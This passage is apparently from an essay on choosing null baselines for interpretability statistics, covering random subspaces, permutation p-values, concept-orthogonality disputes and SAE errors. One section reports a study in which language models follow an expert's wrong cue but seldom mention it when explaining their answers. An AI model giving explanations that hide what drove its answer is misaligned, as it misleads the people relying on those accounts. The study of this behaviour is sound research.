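Neuroscientists were using this kind of null a decade ago. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another while the monkeys saw a target, waited for a signal, and then reached for it. If each neuron's firing rate is a coordinate, the population's activity is a point in a space of 127 or 98 dimensions. Elsayed and colleagues wanted to know whether preparing and making a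 reach use the same directions in this space.

They measured the overlap with an alignment index:

A = tr(DᵀCD) / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₀)

C is the covariance of activity during preparation, the columns of D are the top ten principal components of activity during movement, and σ₁ to σ₁₀ are the ten largest eigenvalues of C. The index divides the preparatory variance that the movement components capture by the most that any ten dimensions could capture. It is 0 if the preparatory and movement components don't overlap and 1 if they coincide.

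The observed index was close to 0 in both monkeys. This alone proves little, because a uniformly random ten-dimensional subspace of a 127-dimensional space captures only 10/127, or 8%, of the variance on average. Its index would also be low, at roughly 0.1. Elsayed and colleagues instead drew 10,000 random subspaces using the covariance of activity over the whole task. These subspaces overlapped more, and the observed index was significantly lower than theirs (p < 0.001). Four existing models of motor cortex also predicted more overlap than the monkeys showed.

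Matching the covariance weakened the evidence from the cosine of 0.08, but it strengthened the evidence here because the claim is that two sets of directions overlap unusually little. Comparing their overlap with a baseline that is itself near zero can't show that.

The index depends on the number of components. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* notes that it is always 1 when there are as many components as neurons, and that with a single component it can be low even when the other dimensions are shared.

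A low index can also come from noise, because two noisy samples of the same subspace won't reach an index of 1. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* therefore adds an upper reference, the alignment between separate portions of data from the same condition.

This matters for *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026), which applied the method to 726 neurons recorded while people played a chase game. The neurons' maps of the player's own position and of other characters' positions had alignment indices of 0.12 to 0.17, significantly below those of 1,000 random subspaces drawn from the combined covariance. But when the researchers split the trials in half, the covariance of the own-position maps was about as weakly similar between the two halves as it was to the covariance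 of the maps for the prey's position. This suggests that noise accounts for some of the apparent separation, though it doesn't refute the finding, because estimates from half the trials are noisier than estimates from all of them.

Elsayed and Cunningham later extended the idea from random subspaces to whole artificial datasets. According to *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, these datasets match the real one in its means and its correlations across time, neurons and conditions. That study used them to test whether rotating patterns of activity were more than a by-product of smooth firing rates. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, patterns that had been significant against such datasets lost significance when the researchers sampled fewer neurons. A pattern can therefore fail to beat a strong null simply because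 there is too little data.

### Draws from real activations

To avoid the Gaussian assumption, a researcher can pick two random groups of n real activations from ordinary text, subtract one group's mean from the other's, and scale the result to length one. This keeps the covariance, the group size and any unusual tokens, and removes only the contrast between the groups. A direction that beats this null stands out from arbitrary differences between the model's activations.

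With large groups, averaging makes these differences close to Gaussian, so the result is usually similar to the covariance-matched null. The two nulls differ when rare tokens with very large activations dominate. If one token in 1,000 has an enormous activation, about 40% of random groups of 900 won't contain such a token. The real-activation null then mixes draws that include one with draws that don't, while the Gaussian null spreads the extra variance over all its draws.

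Even this null doesn't represent real concepts. Tense, formality and topic all produce consistent differences in activations, which might lie along different axes from those that separate random groups. To claim that sycophancy is more closely related to refusal than other concepts are, the researcher has to compute mean differences for other concepts in the same way and compare their cosines with refusal. Nadaf's subspaces for writing style and topic served a similar purpose. The concepts are difficult to choose, because a list of topics would give a different baseline from a list of social behaviours.

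A simpler alternative is to draw random directions from the top principal subspace. Luo and colleagues drew eight normally distributed numbers, used them as weights on the top eight principal components, and scaled the sum to length one. This keeps only the subspace where activations vary most, but it ignores the differences among the eight eigenvalues, so the eighth component counts as much as the first. The cosine between two such directions has a standard deviation of 1/√8, or about 0.35. If a vector beats this baseline in a steering experiment, it does more than push activations along their main axes.

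The restriction can distort a test if the researcher applies it unintentionally. In the orbitofrontal study, the researchers chose not to reduce noise by projecting their data onto the top components. Random vectors drawn from the reduced data would have covered only a small part of the space of possible directions, so the test would have overestimated the probability of finding a given direction by chance.

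Unlike the covariance-matched null, coordinate-wise permutation keeps each coordinate's exact distribution, including any massive values, and destroys the correlations. Reblitz-Richardson used this shuffle to measure how much correlations lower PR. Comparing a result with both nulls helps locate its source. According to Quigley, a result that beats only the covariance-matched null reflects the distributions of individual coordinates. If it beats only the permuted null, it reflects the covariance.

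A related method permutes the entries of a direction instead of the data. *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* shuffled the weights that a direction assigns to neurons, projected the recorded activity onto the result, and repeated this 1,000 times. This is useful for projections, because the activity keeps its correlations, but it makes almost no difference for cosines. If two directions each have entries that average zero, randomly permuting one of them gives cosines with a standard deviation of 1/√(d − 1), practically the same as for uniformly random directions.

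### Shuffled labels and random signs

Unlike these nulls, a permutation null repeats the fitting procedure that produced the learned direction. The researcher shuffles the labels and reruns everything that used them, including any search for the best layer or threshold. This breaks the link between labels and activations but keeps the activations, the number of examples and the freedom to choose things like the layer or threshold. Chericoni and colleagues did this for classifiers that predicted whether a position was on the left or right of the screen. For each of 500 shuffles, they repeated the full procedure of 50 training and test splits.

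Permutation can also provide a baseline for the overlap between two directions. *Brain-wide arousal signals are segregated from movement planning in the superior colliculus* tests whether a direction that tracks pupil size overlaps with one that tracks the target of an eye movement. The researchers kept the pupil direction fixed, shuffled the target angles across trials 1,000 times, and recomputed the second direction after each shuffle.

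For contrast pairs, shuffling all the labels together is wasteful. It would often compare answers to different questions, which brings back the variation in topic that pairing was meant to cancel. Sign randomization keeps the pairs together. If dᵢ is the difference between the activations of the i-th pair, a null direction is

v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ

where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. This keeps the size and axis of every difference and destroys only their consistent orientation.

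The length of v before rescaling is often the most informative quantity. If 900 differences each have a length of 10 and are otherwise unrelated, their average with random signs has a length of about 10/√900, or 0.33. An observed mean difference with a length of 2 would then be six times as long as expected by chance, so the two sides of the pairs differ consistently. Rescaling both vectors to length one discards this evidence and leaves only their orientation. Luo and colleagues found that sign-randomized directions often stay closely aligned with the original.

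The method assumes that without a real effect, swapping the two members of a pair would make no difference. Any consistent difference between the two sides will violate this assumption. If the sycophantic answers are always longer, the direction will beat the null because of their length. The researcher can conclude that the two sides differ, but needs better examples to conclude that they differ in sycophancy.

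### A direction that beat one null and failed the other

In Eftekharizadeh's *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), the result depended on the choice between a covariance-matched null and a shuffled-label null. Language models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models seldom mentioned the cue when explaining their answers. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanation used the cue anyway.

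For each item, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction that distinguishes the option named by the cue from another wrong option, then erased that direction from the activation at the end of the question and measured the change in the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation. The change is scaled so that 1 equals the change produced by naming the other option in the cue.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted model explained about 95% of the variation between cues in held-out data. Erasing the direction had a small effect, 0.0028, but it exceeded the effect of covariance-matched directions in all three runs. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the option labels in the training examples and refitted the direction the same way. The scrambled directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The result therefore failed the test Eftekharizadeh had set in advance, which required the upper confidence limit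 for this share to be below 50%. Most of the effect evidently didn't depend on information about which option the cue had named.

Eftekharizadeh also checked how much each intervention changed the activations, because erasing one unit vector can remove a larger projection than erasing another. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the scrambled directions removed 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as erasing the real one, so the comparison was reasonably fair. Erasing the covariance-matched directions removed about 1.9 times as much, but still had less effect than erasing the real one.

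A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the same test on a different intervention, which replaces the projection with its value under the other cue. But the real direction changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled directions and twelve times as much as the covariance-matched ones, so the size of the change could explain the pass. Scrambling isn't a perfect control either, since it also changes which pairs of options the fitting procedure compares. Still, a researcher who had used only the covariance-matched null would have reported a positive result for Llama-3.2-3B.

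### What the nulls show about word embeddings

Quigley applies several nulls to the same set of word embeddings and gets different answers for different measurements. Word embeddings assign each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. Quigley took 2,000 words from each of two collections of 300-dimensional embeddings, GloVe and Word2Vec, and scaled every vector to length one.

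One measurement estimates the local dimension, the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical word. It compares the distance to a word's 20th nearest neighbour with the distances to closer neighbours. The closest neighbours are much nearer than the 20th in a low-dimensional cloud, but this gap shrinks as the dimension rises, until all 20 are at almost the same distance.

| Measurement | GloVe | Covariance-matched null | Word2Vec | Covariance-matched null |
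|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local dimension | 25.9 | 60.6 | 27.2 | 71.3 |
| Neighbourhood overlap (Ollivier–Ricci curvature) | 0.167 | 0.075 | 0.134 | 0.052 |
| Hyperbolicity ratio | 0.095 | 0.107 | 0.086 | 0.100 |

The null values for local dimension are low, even though the Gaussian draws fill all 300 dimensions, because the estimator underestimates large dimensions. An estimate of 26 therefore doesn't mean that the words lie on a 26-dimensional surface. But it is less than half the estimate for Gaussian data with the same covariance, and the gap is more than 100 null standard deviations, which is evidence of structure beyond the covariance.

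The hyperbolicity ratio, which is supposed to be low when data are arranged like a tree, is only 1.3 standard deviations below the null for GloVe and 2.0 for Word2Vec. Gaussian data with no tree structure would give similarly low values. Earlier work by Khrulkov and colleagues took low values as a sign that data suit hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which trees fit well.

The isotropic null would have been almost useless here, because every measurement on GloVe and all but one on Word2Vec differed from it by more than three standard deviations.

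A gap between embeddings and their covariance-matched null doesn't show where the structure comes from. To find out, Quigley trained new embeddings on 500 million tokens of Wikipedia, and again on three copies with the words shuffled, which keeps each word's frequency but destroys its context. The local dimension of skip-gram embeddings was 33.8 below the null with intact text but only 4.6 below with shuffled text, or 13% of the original gap. So most of the gap depends on which words occur together.

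By contrast, skip-gram embeddings trained on shuffled text reproduced 91% of the excess neighbourhood overlap. Unlike in the original embeddings, this excess came from a few words that were neighbours of hundreds of others. The source of the original excess therefore remains unclear, and the evidence doesn't show that it comes from the meaning of the text.

The main weakness is that Quigley used only ten draws for each null, which is enough to show that 26 is far from 61 but not to settle close cases. Two random samples of GloVe words also differed from each other by about three null standard deviations on some measurements. Quigley estimates that a difference would have to reach about seven standard deviations to be convincing.

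### Testing the cosine of 0.08

The researcher who found a cosine of 0.08 between the sycophancy and refusal directions can compare it with several nulls. Each null keeps the refusal direction fixed and replaces the sycophancy direction.

```
s[1..n] = activation differences for the n sycophancy pairs
r[1..m] = activation differences for the m refusal pairs
X       = activations on ordinary text, same layer and position

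unit(v)  = v / length(v)
refusal  = unit(mean of r)
observed = unit(mean of s) · refusal
L        = cholesky(covariance of X)

for b = 1 to B:
    g = d independent standard normal numbers
    covariance_null[b] = unit(L g) · refusal

    P, Q = two random groups of n activations from X
    activation_null[b] = unit(mean of P − mean of Q) · refusal

    e[1..n] = random signs, +1 or −1
    sign_null[b] = unit(mean of e[i] × s[i]) · refusal

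for k = 1 to K other concepts:
    concept_null[k] = unit(mean difference for concept k) · refusal

for each null:
    exceedances = number of draws with |draw| ≥ |observed|
    p = (1 + exceedances) / (number of draws + 1)
    report observed, mean and standard deviation of draws, p

apply Holm's correction to the p-values
```

At a PR of 40, about 610 of 999 covariance-matched draws would typically count as exceedances, and p would be about 0.61.

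The code assumes that the two directions come from separate examples. If the researcher had subtracted the same neutral examples to build both, the null directions would also need to share a subtracted group. Suppose a, b and c are averages of three equally large random groups of activations. The average inner product of a − c and b − c is the variance of c, and the squared length of each is twice that on average, so their cosine is about 0.5 even though both directions are meaningless.

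#### Why the formula adds 1

If the null is true, the observed value is one more draw from it, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values. The probability that at most k of the other B draws are at least as large as the observed value is therefore (k + 1)/(B + 1). *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) obtains the same result by averaging over all the data that could have occurred.

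They also show that the more obvious fraction, k/B, rejects true nulls too often. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, it rejects a true null 2/21, or 9.5%, of the time. The error is worse in large searches, because k/B can be exactly zero, and no correction for multiple tests can raise a p-value of zero. In their example, if a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, around 30 genes will have a p-value of zero even if none has any effect. By the same calculation, a search through an SAE dictionary of 32,768 entries would produce about 33 p-values of zero.

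*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives another explanation for the extra 1. If the researcher includes the original, unshuffled labelling among the permutations, the plain fraction becomes correct. When random shuffles can repeat, the formula gives a p-value slightly above the exact one, which makes false positives slightly less likely.

#### How many draws are enough?

With B draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a single test needs at least 19 draws to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. The comparison with other concepts therefore needs at least 19 of them to reach 0.05. Small datasets also limit the number of distinct draws. Five contrast pairs have only 2⁵ = 32 sign patterns, and more draws will only repeat them.

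Testing several nulls, layers or concepts raises the requirement. Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false positive below a chosen threshold. The researcher sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first product above the threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.012 and 0.03, the products are 0.012, 0.024 and 0.03, so all three tests pass at a threshold of 0.05 and none pass at 0.01.

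For m tests at threshold α, the smallest attainable p-value must be at most α/m, which takes at least m/α − 1 draws. Luo and colleagues planned to test three nulls at 0.01 and began with 100 draws for each, but the smallest corrected p-value they could get was 3/101, or about 0.03. They needed at least 299 draws and used 320. Testing 32 layers at 0.05 takes 639 draws, and testing 32,768 dictionary entries takes 655,359. For a search this large, it takes much less compute to repeat the whole search in each draw and compare the best real score with the best null scores, because that is a single test however many candidates it covers. Gröger and colleagues did this for similarity between models.

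A researcher who claims success only if the direction beats every null doesn't strictly need the correction, because the largest p-value already limits the risk of a false claim. The correction is necessary if beating any single null would count as success.

These are minimums. With 100 draws, the estimate of a true p-value of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.022, so it could easily fall on either side of the threshold. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is 0.007.

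#### Why the effect size has to accompany the p-value

A tiny effect can have a very small p-value if there is enough data. Chericoni and colleagues compared the correlations between pairs of neurons in one map with those in another. Their 726 neurons form more than 260,000 pairs. The relation was significant in every comparison (p < 0.001), but it explained only 0.7% to 2% of the variation, and they rightly described the maps as largely distinct. In Qwen3-8B, one of Eftekharizadeh's interventions had an effect whose confidence interval excluded zero, but it was only about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the cue.

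Counting standard deviations doesn't solve the problem, because even a small difference spans many standard deviations when the null is narrow. The researcher should report the cosine of 0.08, the mean and standard deviation of each null, and the p-values.

### Matching claims to nulls

| Claim | Null | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vectors are not independent, uniformly random directions | Isotropic | Number of dimensions | Everything else |
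| A result depends on more than the covariance of the activations | Covariance-matched Gaussian | Mean, covariance, PR | Clusters, heavy tails, labels |
| A direction stands out from arbitrary differences in this model | Differences between random groups of real activations | Covariance, unusual tokens, group size | The contrast between the groups |
| A steering vector does more than push along the main axes | Random directions in the top principal subspace | The dominant subspace | Differences among its eigenvalues, all other directions |
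| A result depends on how coordinates vary together | Coordinate-wise permutation | Each coordinate's distribution | Correlations between coordinates |
| A fitted direction reflects its labels and not the fitting or the search | Shuffled labels, full procedure rerun | Activations, sample size, every choice made along the way | The link between labels and activations |
| The two sides of contrast pairs differ consistently | Sign randomization | Size and axis of each pair's difference | Their shared orientation |
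| Two concepts are more closely related than other concepts are | Mean differences for other concepts, built the same way | The recipe and the presence of a real concept | The particular concept |
| Two subspaces overlap less than expected | Random subspaces drawn from the covariance, plus repeated samples of one condition | Covariance, number of components | The division into two conditions |
| Structure comes from the context of words in the training text | Retraining on shuffled text | Word frequencies, training method | Which words occur together |

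## Does a cosine near zero show that two concepts are represented separately?

A cosine near zero does not by itself show that a model represents two concepts separately, because we would expect the same result if neither direction had anything to do with its concept. Suppose the sycophancy and refusal directions had a cosine of 0.01 instead of 0.08. Two uniformly random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine between −0.01 and 0.01 about 48% of the time.

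This problem was central to a dispute over how language models represent hierarchies such as animal, mammal and dog. One side reported orthogonality as a discovery, and the other replied that almost everything in the space was orthogonal.

### An inner product for vocabulary vectors

The dispute concerns the last step of a language model. The final layer produces a context vector λ for the text so far, and each token y in the vocabulary has its own vector γ(y). The inner product λ · γ(y) is the token's score, or logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

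P(y) = exp(λ · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ · γ(y′))

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that training doesn't fix the angles between vocabulary vectors. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of every vocabulary vector by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every context vector by 10. The scores don't change, so the model behaves identically. But the vocabulary directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.98.

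Before we can interpret a cosine, we need a reason to prefer one inner product over the others. Park and colleagues propose that concepts that can vary independently of each other should be orthogonal. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They call such concepts causally separable, and they call an inner product that makes them orthogonal a causal inner product.

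To find one, they assume that a random vocabulary word's value on one concept tells us little about its value on a separable one. Learning that a word is French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This assumption narrows the choice to a family of inner products with d free parameters. They have no principle for choosing within the family and use the simplest member:

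⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

This is the ordinary inner product after whitening the vocabulary vectors.

Whitening raises the participation ratio to d, so token vectors are nearly orthogonal by default. In Gemma-2B, the small open model at the center of the dispute, d is 2,048 and the typical cosine between two tokens is about 0.022.

### Animals, mammals and birds

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended this approach to hierarchies. They require that adding the "animal" vector to a context vector makes animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities of mammals and birds. Every animal word must then have the same inner product with the animal vector, and every other word must have an inner product of zero (for a suitable choice of origin). From this they prove that

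ℓ_animal ⊥ (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal)

where ℓ is a concept's vector and ⊥ means "is orthogonal to". This doesn't make "animal" and "mammal" orthogonal. The mammal vector is the animal vector plus a perpendicular part that distinguishes mammals from other animals. Mammal and bird should even have a substantial positive cosine, because both contain the animal vector.

They also claim that the vectors for k categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, form a simplex if the model can set the categories' probabilities freely. The simplex is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

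They tested the theory on WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, using the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector with linear discriminant analysis, a method for finding a direction that separates the category's words from the rest and gives the category's words about the same projection. As predicted, the cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to zero.

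### Joy, sadness and random words

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique, ran the same code on other word lists. One set covered emotions, including joy and sadness. Another consisted of five categories of about 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These random categories also appeared orthogonal and formed simplices. The original animal categories did too when the critique replaced Gemma's vocabulary vectors with random, untrained ones.

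The objection to the simplices is decisive, because random vectors almost always form them too. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. A handful of random vectors in 2,048 dimensions practically never line up in these ways. Park, the first author of the original work, replied on the forum LessWrong that its contribution was to give concept vectors a length, and that the simplices follow from this. The theory also predicts that each category's words cluster at the corners, which is a more demanding test. Park writes that the words are slightly dispersed in practice.

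The emotion example is much weaker. The critics expected joy words to have negative projections on the sadness vector, because joy and sadness are opposites, but the projections spread around zero. Park pointed out that the plot didn't use a joy vector. A joy vector computed from the critics' word list has a cosine of 0.22 with the sadness vector, which is ten times the standard deviation for random directions. The positive sign makes sense because joy and sadness are both emotions, and a sentence that begins "She was overcome with" makes both words more likely.

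The critics make a theoretical argument about the orthogonality result. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, and the theorem would hold for any categories we invent. Suppose we call tokens a, b and c "bleggs" and token a alone a "lant". With orthonormal token vectors, the blegg vector is (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector is a. Their difference is (2a − b − c)/3, and its inner product with the blegg vector is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0.

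Gemma has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be orthogonal. The critics argue that the result should still hold approximately, because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal. That explanation is incomplete, because orthogonality between concepts would push the measured value far from zero. If a child vector c and a parent vector p are orthogonal and equally long, then (c − p) · p is −|p|², and the cosine between c − p and p is −0.71. The result in the blegg example depends on the lant also being a blegg.

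### The set-inclusion calculation

We can use simple averages of random vectors to work out the effect of overlapping word lists. Park and colleagues give a similar derivation and note that their estimated vectors are close to such averages.

Suppose every word has an independent random vector with mean zero and variance 1 in each of d coordinates. The squared length of each vector averages d, and the inner product of two different words' vectors averages zero. The parent list has n words, and the child list consists of m of them. Let p be the average of the vectors in the parent list and c the average of those in the child list.

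In the product c · p, only the m words on both lists contribute on average:

E[c · p] = (1/mn) × m × d = d/n

In p · p, each of the n words contributes once:

E[p · p] = (1/n²) × n × d = d/n

When a child list is inside its parent list, c · p and p · p have the same average, so (c − p) · p averages zero even though the vectors are meaningless. If the vectors are normally distributed, c − p and p are also independent, so their cosine varies around zero by only about 1/√d.

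If the lists have no words in common, c · p averages zero and (c − p) · p averages −d/n. The squared length of c − p is about d/m + d/n, so the cosine is about

−√(m / (m + n))

An intermediate case matters for the reply to the critics. Suppose we keep a random share q of each list, choosing separately for parent and child. Some of the child's remaining words are then missing from the parent's. The same algebra gives a cosine of about

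−(1 − q) / √(n/m + 1 − 2q)

The table shows the predicted cosines for meaningless vectors.

| Word lists | Parent list twice as long as child list | Five times as long | Ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child list inside parent list | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random 70% of each list, chosen separately | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.10 |
| No words in common | −0.58 | −0.41 | −0.30 |

### What the new baselines settle

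Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the revised paper added two. The first replaces the true parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosines moved far from zero, which Park and colleagues took as a sign that the orthogonality isn't just a result of high dimensions. They are right that near-orthogonality between concepts can't explain the result. But a random parent usually doesn't contain the child's words, so the calculation predicts a negative cosine whether or not the categories mean anything, and this baseline can't show that the orthogonality reflects meaning.

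The second baseline shuffles the vocabulary vectors among the words. The child list still lies inside the parent list, but the "mammal" list might now contain the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running". With the full word lists, the shuffled cosines were also close to zero, so the critics were right that orthogonality can appear even when the groupings are meaningless. This also explains why an untrained vocabulary reproduced the orthogonality.

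Park and colleagues then estimated each vector from a separately chosen 70% of its words. The shuffled cosines fell to around −0.2, in line with the calculation, while the real ones stayed near zero. This difference, which set inclusion can't explain, probably arises because words in a real category share a component. Two different samples of animal words then give nearly the same animal vector, so it matters little which words are missing.

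Other results support this explanation. Held-out words had about the same projection on their category's vector as the words used to estimate it, but this match disappeared after shuffling. Sibling categories such as mammal and bird had clearly positive cosines, but were nearly orthogonal after shuffling. Both results are better evidence of structure than the orthogonality is, because random vectors would not produce them.

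It is less clear how much the orthogonality adds. If the children divide up all of a parent's words, the parent's average is the weighted average of its children's averages. The weighted child-minus-parent differences then sum to zero, so their inner products with the parent have a weighted average of zero for any vectors. Only the closeness of each individual inner product to zero is informative, and the fitting method encourages that too, because it favours directions on which all of a category's words have similar projections. The result still isn't guaranteed, since the cosines were no longer near zero when Park and colleagues centered the vocabulary vectors without whitening them.

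The shuffled baseline also removes every similarity between words, not just the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, looked for a simpler source of the pattern and found that the tendency of two words to appear near each other in text falls roughly exponentially with their distance in WordNet. They built artificial word vectors from the fitted curve alone and repeated the parent–child test. The cosines were again close to but not exactly zero, and a shuffled-parent baseline was displaced, as in Gemma.

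Ordinary word statistics are therefore enough to produce the pattern, without a mechanism that the model developed for handling hierarchies. The hierarchy is still real, since Nava and Wyart put WordNet distances into their own model at the start. But orthogonality becomes weaker evidence that the model arranges concepts this way so that it can change one without disturbing another.

### Randomized eigenvectors in 17 models

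The dispute leaves open whether the causal inner product is useful for anything else. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether it helps carry concept directions from one language to another. They computed a covariance matrix from each language's vocabulary vectors, whitened the two spaces, and found the rotation that best aligned them. They used that rotation to carry a concept's direction into the target language, undid the target's whitening, and measured the cosine between the result and the same concept's direction computed in that language. For comparison, they repeated the alignment without whitening.

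Whitening might help because the covariance matrix picks out meaningful directions, or simply because shrinking a few dominant directions helps, whatever they represent. To separate these explanations, Acharya and colleagues built fake covariance matrices with the real eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. This null preserves how unevenly the variance is distributed, but not which directions have more of it.

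They ran the comparison on 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening beat alignment without whitening 50.3% of the time with the real matrices and 51.0% of the time with the fake ones (p = 0.95 for the difference). The average gains in cosine were 0.0009 and 0.0010, respectively.

Whitening won about half the time, as we'd expect if it made no difference. Acharya and colleagues therefore had hardly any benefit to explain when they concluded that any benefit comes from damping high-variance directions. The experiment gives no reason to use the causal inner product for this task. It provides little evidence about other tasks, such as steering within one language, and it doesn't test hierarchical orthogonality. It also lacks a positive control, so we can't tell how large an advantage would have to be for the test to detect it.

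### What evidence of separateness would look like

A low cosine is informative if the null predicts a higher one. For example, the sibling categories mammal and bird have a clearly positive cosine, so a cosine of zero between two other siblings would be unusual and would need an explanation, unlike a cosine of zero between two unrelated categories.

The null cosines for the sycophancy and refusal directions center on zero, so we need to test whether 0.01 is closer to zero than expected by chance. In a layer with a participation ratio of 40, cosines between unrelated mean differences have a standard deviation of 0.158. About 5% of them fall between −0.01 and 0.01, compared with 48% for uniformly random directions. A single cosine of 0.01 is therefore weak evidence of unusual separation, even against unrelated mean differences, which are the better null. Stronger evidence would require many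 pairs of concepts whose cosines were consistently closer to zero than the null's.

Noise can lower the cosine between two concepts, just as it lowers the alignment index in neuroscience. A researcher who reports a low cosine should therefore also report the cosine between repeated estimates of the same concept.

Even a convincingly low cosine describes only the geometry. To find out whether a model can change one concept without changing another, a researcher has to intervene. Park and colleagues added a unit vector pointing from "plant" to "animal" to Gemma's context vectors and measured the change in the log ratio of two words' probabilities. The log ratio rose by an average of 5.13 (standard deviation 1.17) for pairs of one plant word and one animal word, and changed by an average of −0.06 (standard deviation 1.22) for pairs of one mammal word and one reptile word.

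The small average change for mammals and reptiles is again close to what we would expect by default. After whitening, the vocabulary has variance 1 along every direction, so the projections of two random tokens on any unit vector differ by zero on average, with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The intervention still affected individual pairs, since a change of 1.22 alters the ratio of two probabilities by a factor of 3.4. The large change for plants and animals is more informative, but it probably overstates the effect because Park and colleagues tested the vector on the words they had used to estimate it. Because the last step of the model is linear up to the softmax, each change is the inner product of the added vector and the difference between two vocabulary vectors. This product is the same for every context, so the intervention adds little to the geometric measurements.

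Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, use a stricter criterion based on the full output distribution. Steering from male to female after the words "He is my" should move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". They measure unwanted changes by combining each pair like "father" and "mother" into one item, then computing the KL divergence between the resulting distributions before and after steering.

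By this standard, the usual method of adding a steering vector can fail even when it changes the intended concept. In Gemma-3-4B, steering verbs toward the third person, from "maintain" to "maintains", temporarily shifted a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to". Park and colleagues argue that a flat geometry can't capture how these vectors determine the model's output. Their alternative adds the steering vector to the probability-weighted average of the vocabulary vectors, then finds the context vector that produces the new average. They prove that this causes the least off-target change for a given change in the concept, if the distribution separates cleanly into concept and off-target parts.

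None of these methods transfers directly to sycophancy and refusal. Whitening the vocabulary gives an inner product only for the final layer, and the hierarchy method needs concepts that correspond to single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models (2026)* notes that this requirement excludes even "Babe Ruth" as an example of a baseball player. It also distinguishes evidence that a method can recover and steer a concept's parent from a stronger causal test of whether an edit fits the rest of the hierarchy.

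For sycophancy and refusal, the researcher can still apply the same principle by measuring behaviour. They would steer the model along the sycophancy direction until sycophantic answers became, say, 20 percentage points more common, and record how often it refused harmful requests. Then they would steer along the refusal direction and measure sycophancy. An unchanged refusal rate in the first test would be evidence that the two are represented separately only if steering along the refusal direction, at a similar strength, did change that rate on the same prompts. Otherwise the test might be unable to detect a change in refusals.

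## Why do random perturbations disturb a model so little?

Moving a model's activations in a random direction usually changes its output less than moving them the same distance in a direction taken from the model. In 2024 this led to a dispute about whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make unusually harmful errors, and the answer depended on which baseline the errors were compared with.

### SAE errors that looked pathological

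An SAE's reconstruction of an activation differs from the original by some distance ε. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. For comparison, Gurnee moved the same activations a distance ε in a uniformly random direction. Over 2 million tokens, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the reconstructions as for the random moves, depending on the layer.

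Gurnee called these errors pathological. If SAE errors were like random noise, the two figures would be about equal, and researchers could improve SAEs just by making the errors shorter. SAEs tend to make activations too short, but Gurnee found that this didn't explain the gap. Errors that accumulate over many tokens didn't explain it either, because the ratio stayed above two when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

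### What later layers read

One researcher suggested in reply that later layers take inner products between the activation and particular directions, and that a small random vector is nearly orthogonal to all of them. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the random vector typically changes each inner product by 0.036ε. If there are 24,576 such directions, one for each entry in the SAEs that Gurnee used, the largest change is typically about 0.15ε. If the model filters out small changes as noise, the random vector has almost no effect, while an error concentrated on a few of the directions is not filtered out. On this account, Gurnee's result is weak evidence in favor of SAEs, because it suggests that their errors lie along directions the model uses.

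Near-orthogonality can't explain the result by itself, because the changes are small but numerous. If the 24,576 directions are spread evenly over the space, the squared changes from a random vector add up to 24,576/768, or 32, times ε². A vector pointing along one of the directions gives a total of 33ε², of which 32ε² comes from its small overlaps with the others. A model that responded to the total would respond almost equally to both vectors. So either the model also discards small changes, or its output depends much more on some parts of the space than on others.

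Gurnee thought the mechanism made sense but that the full story was more complicated. The mechanism predicts that SAE errors always do much more damage than random vectors, but they did far more damage on only some tokens and about as much on others.

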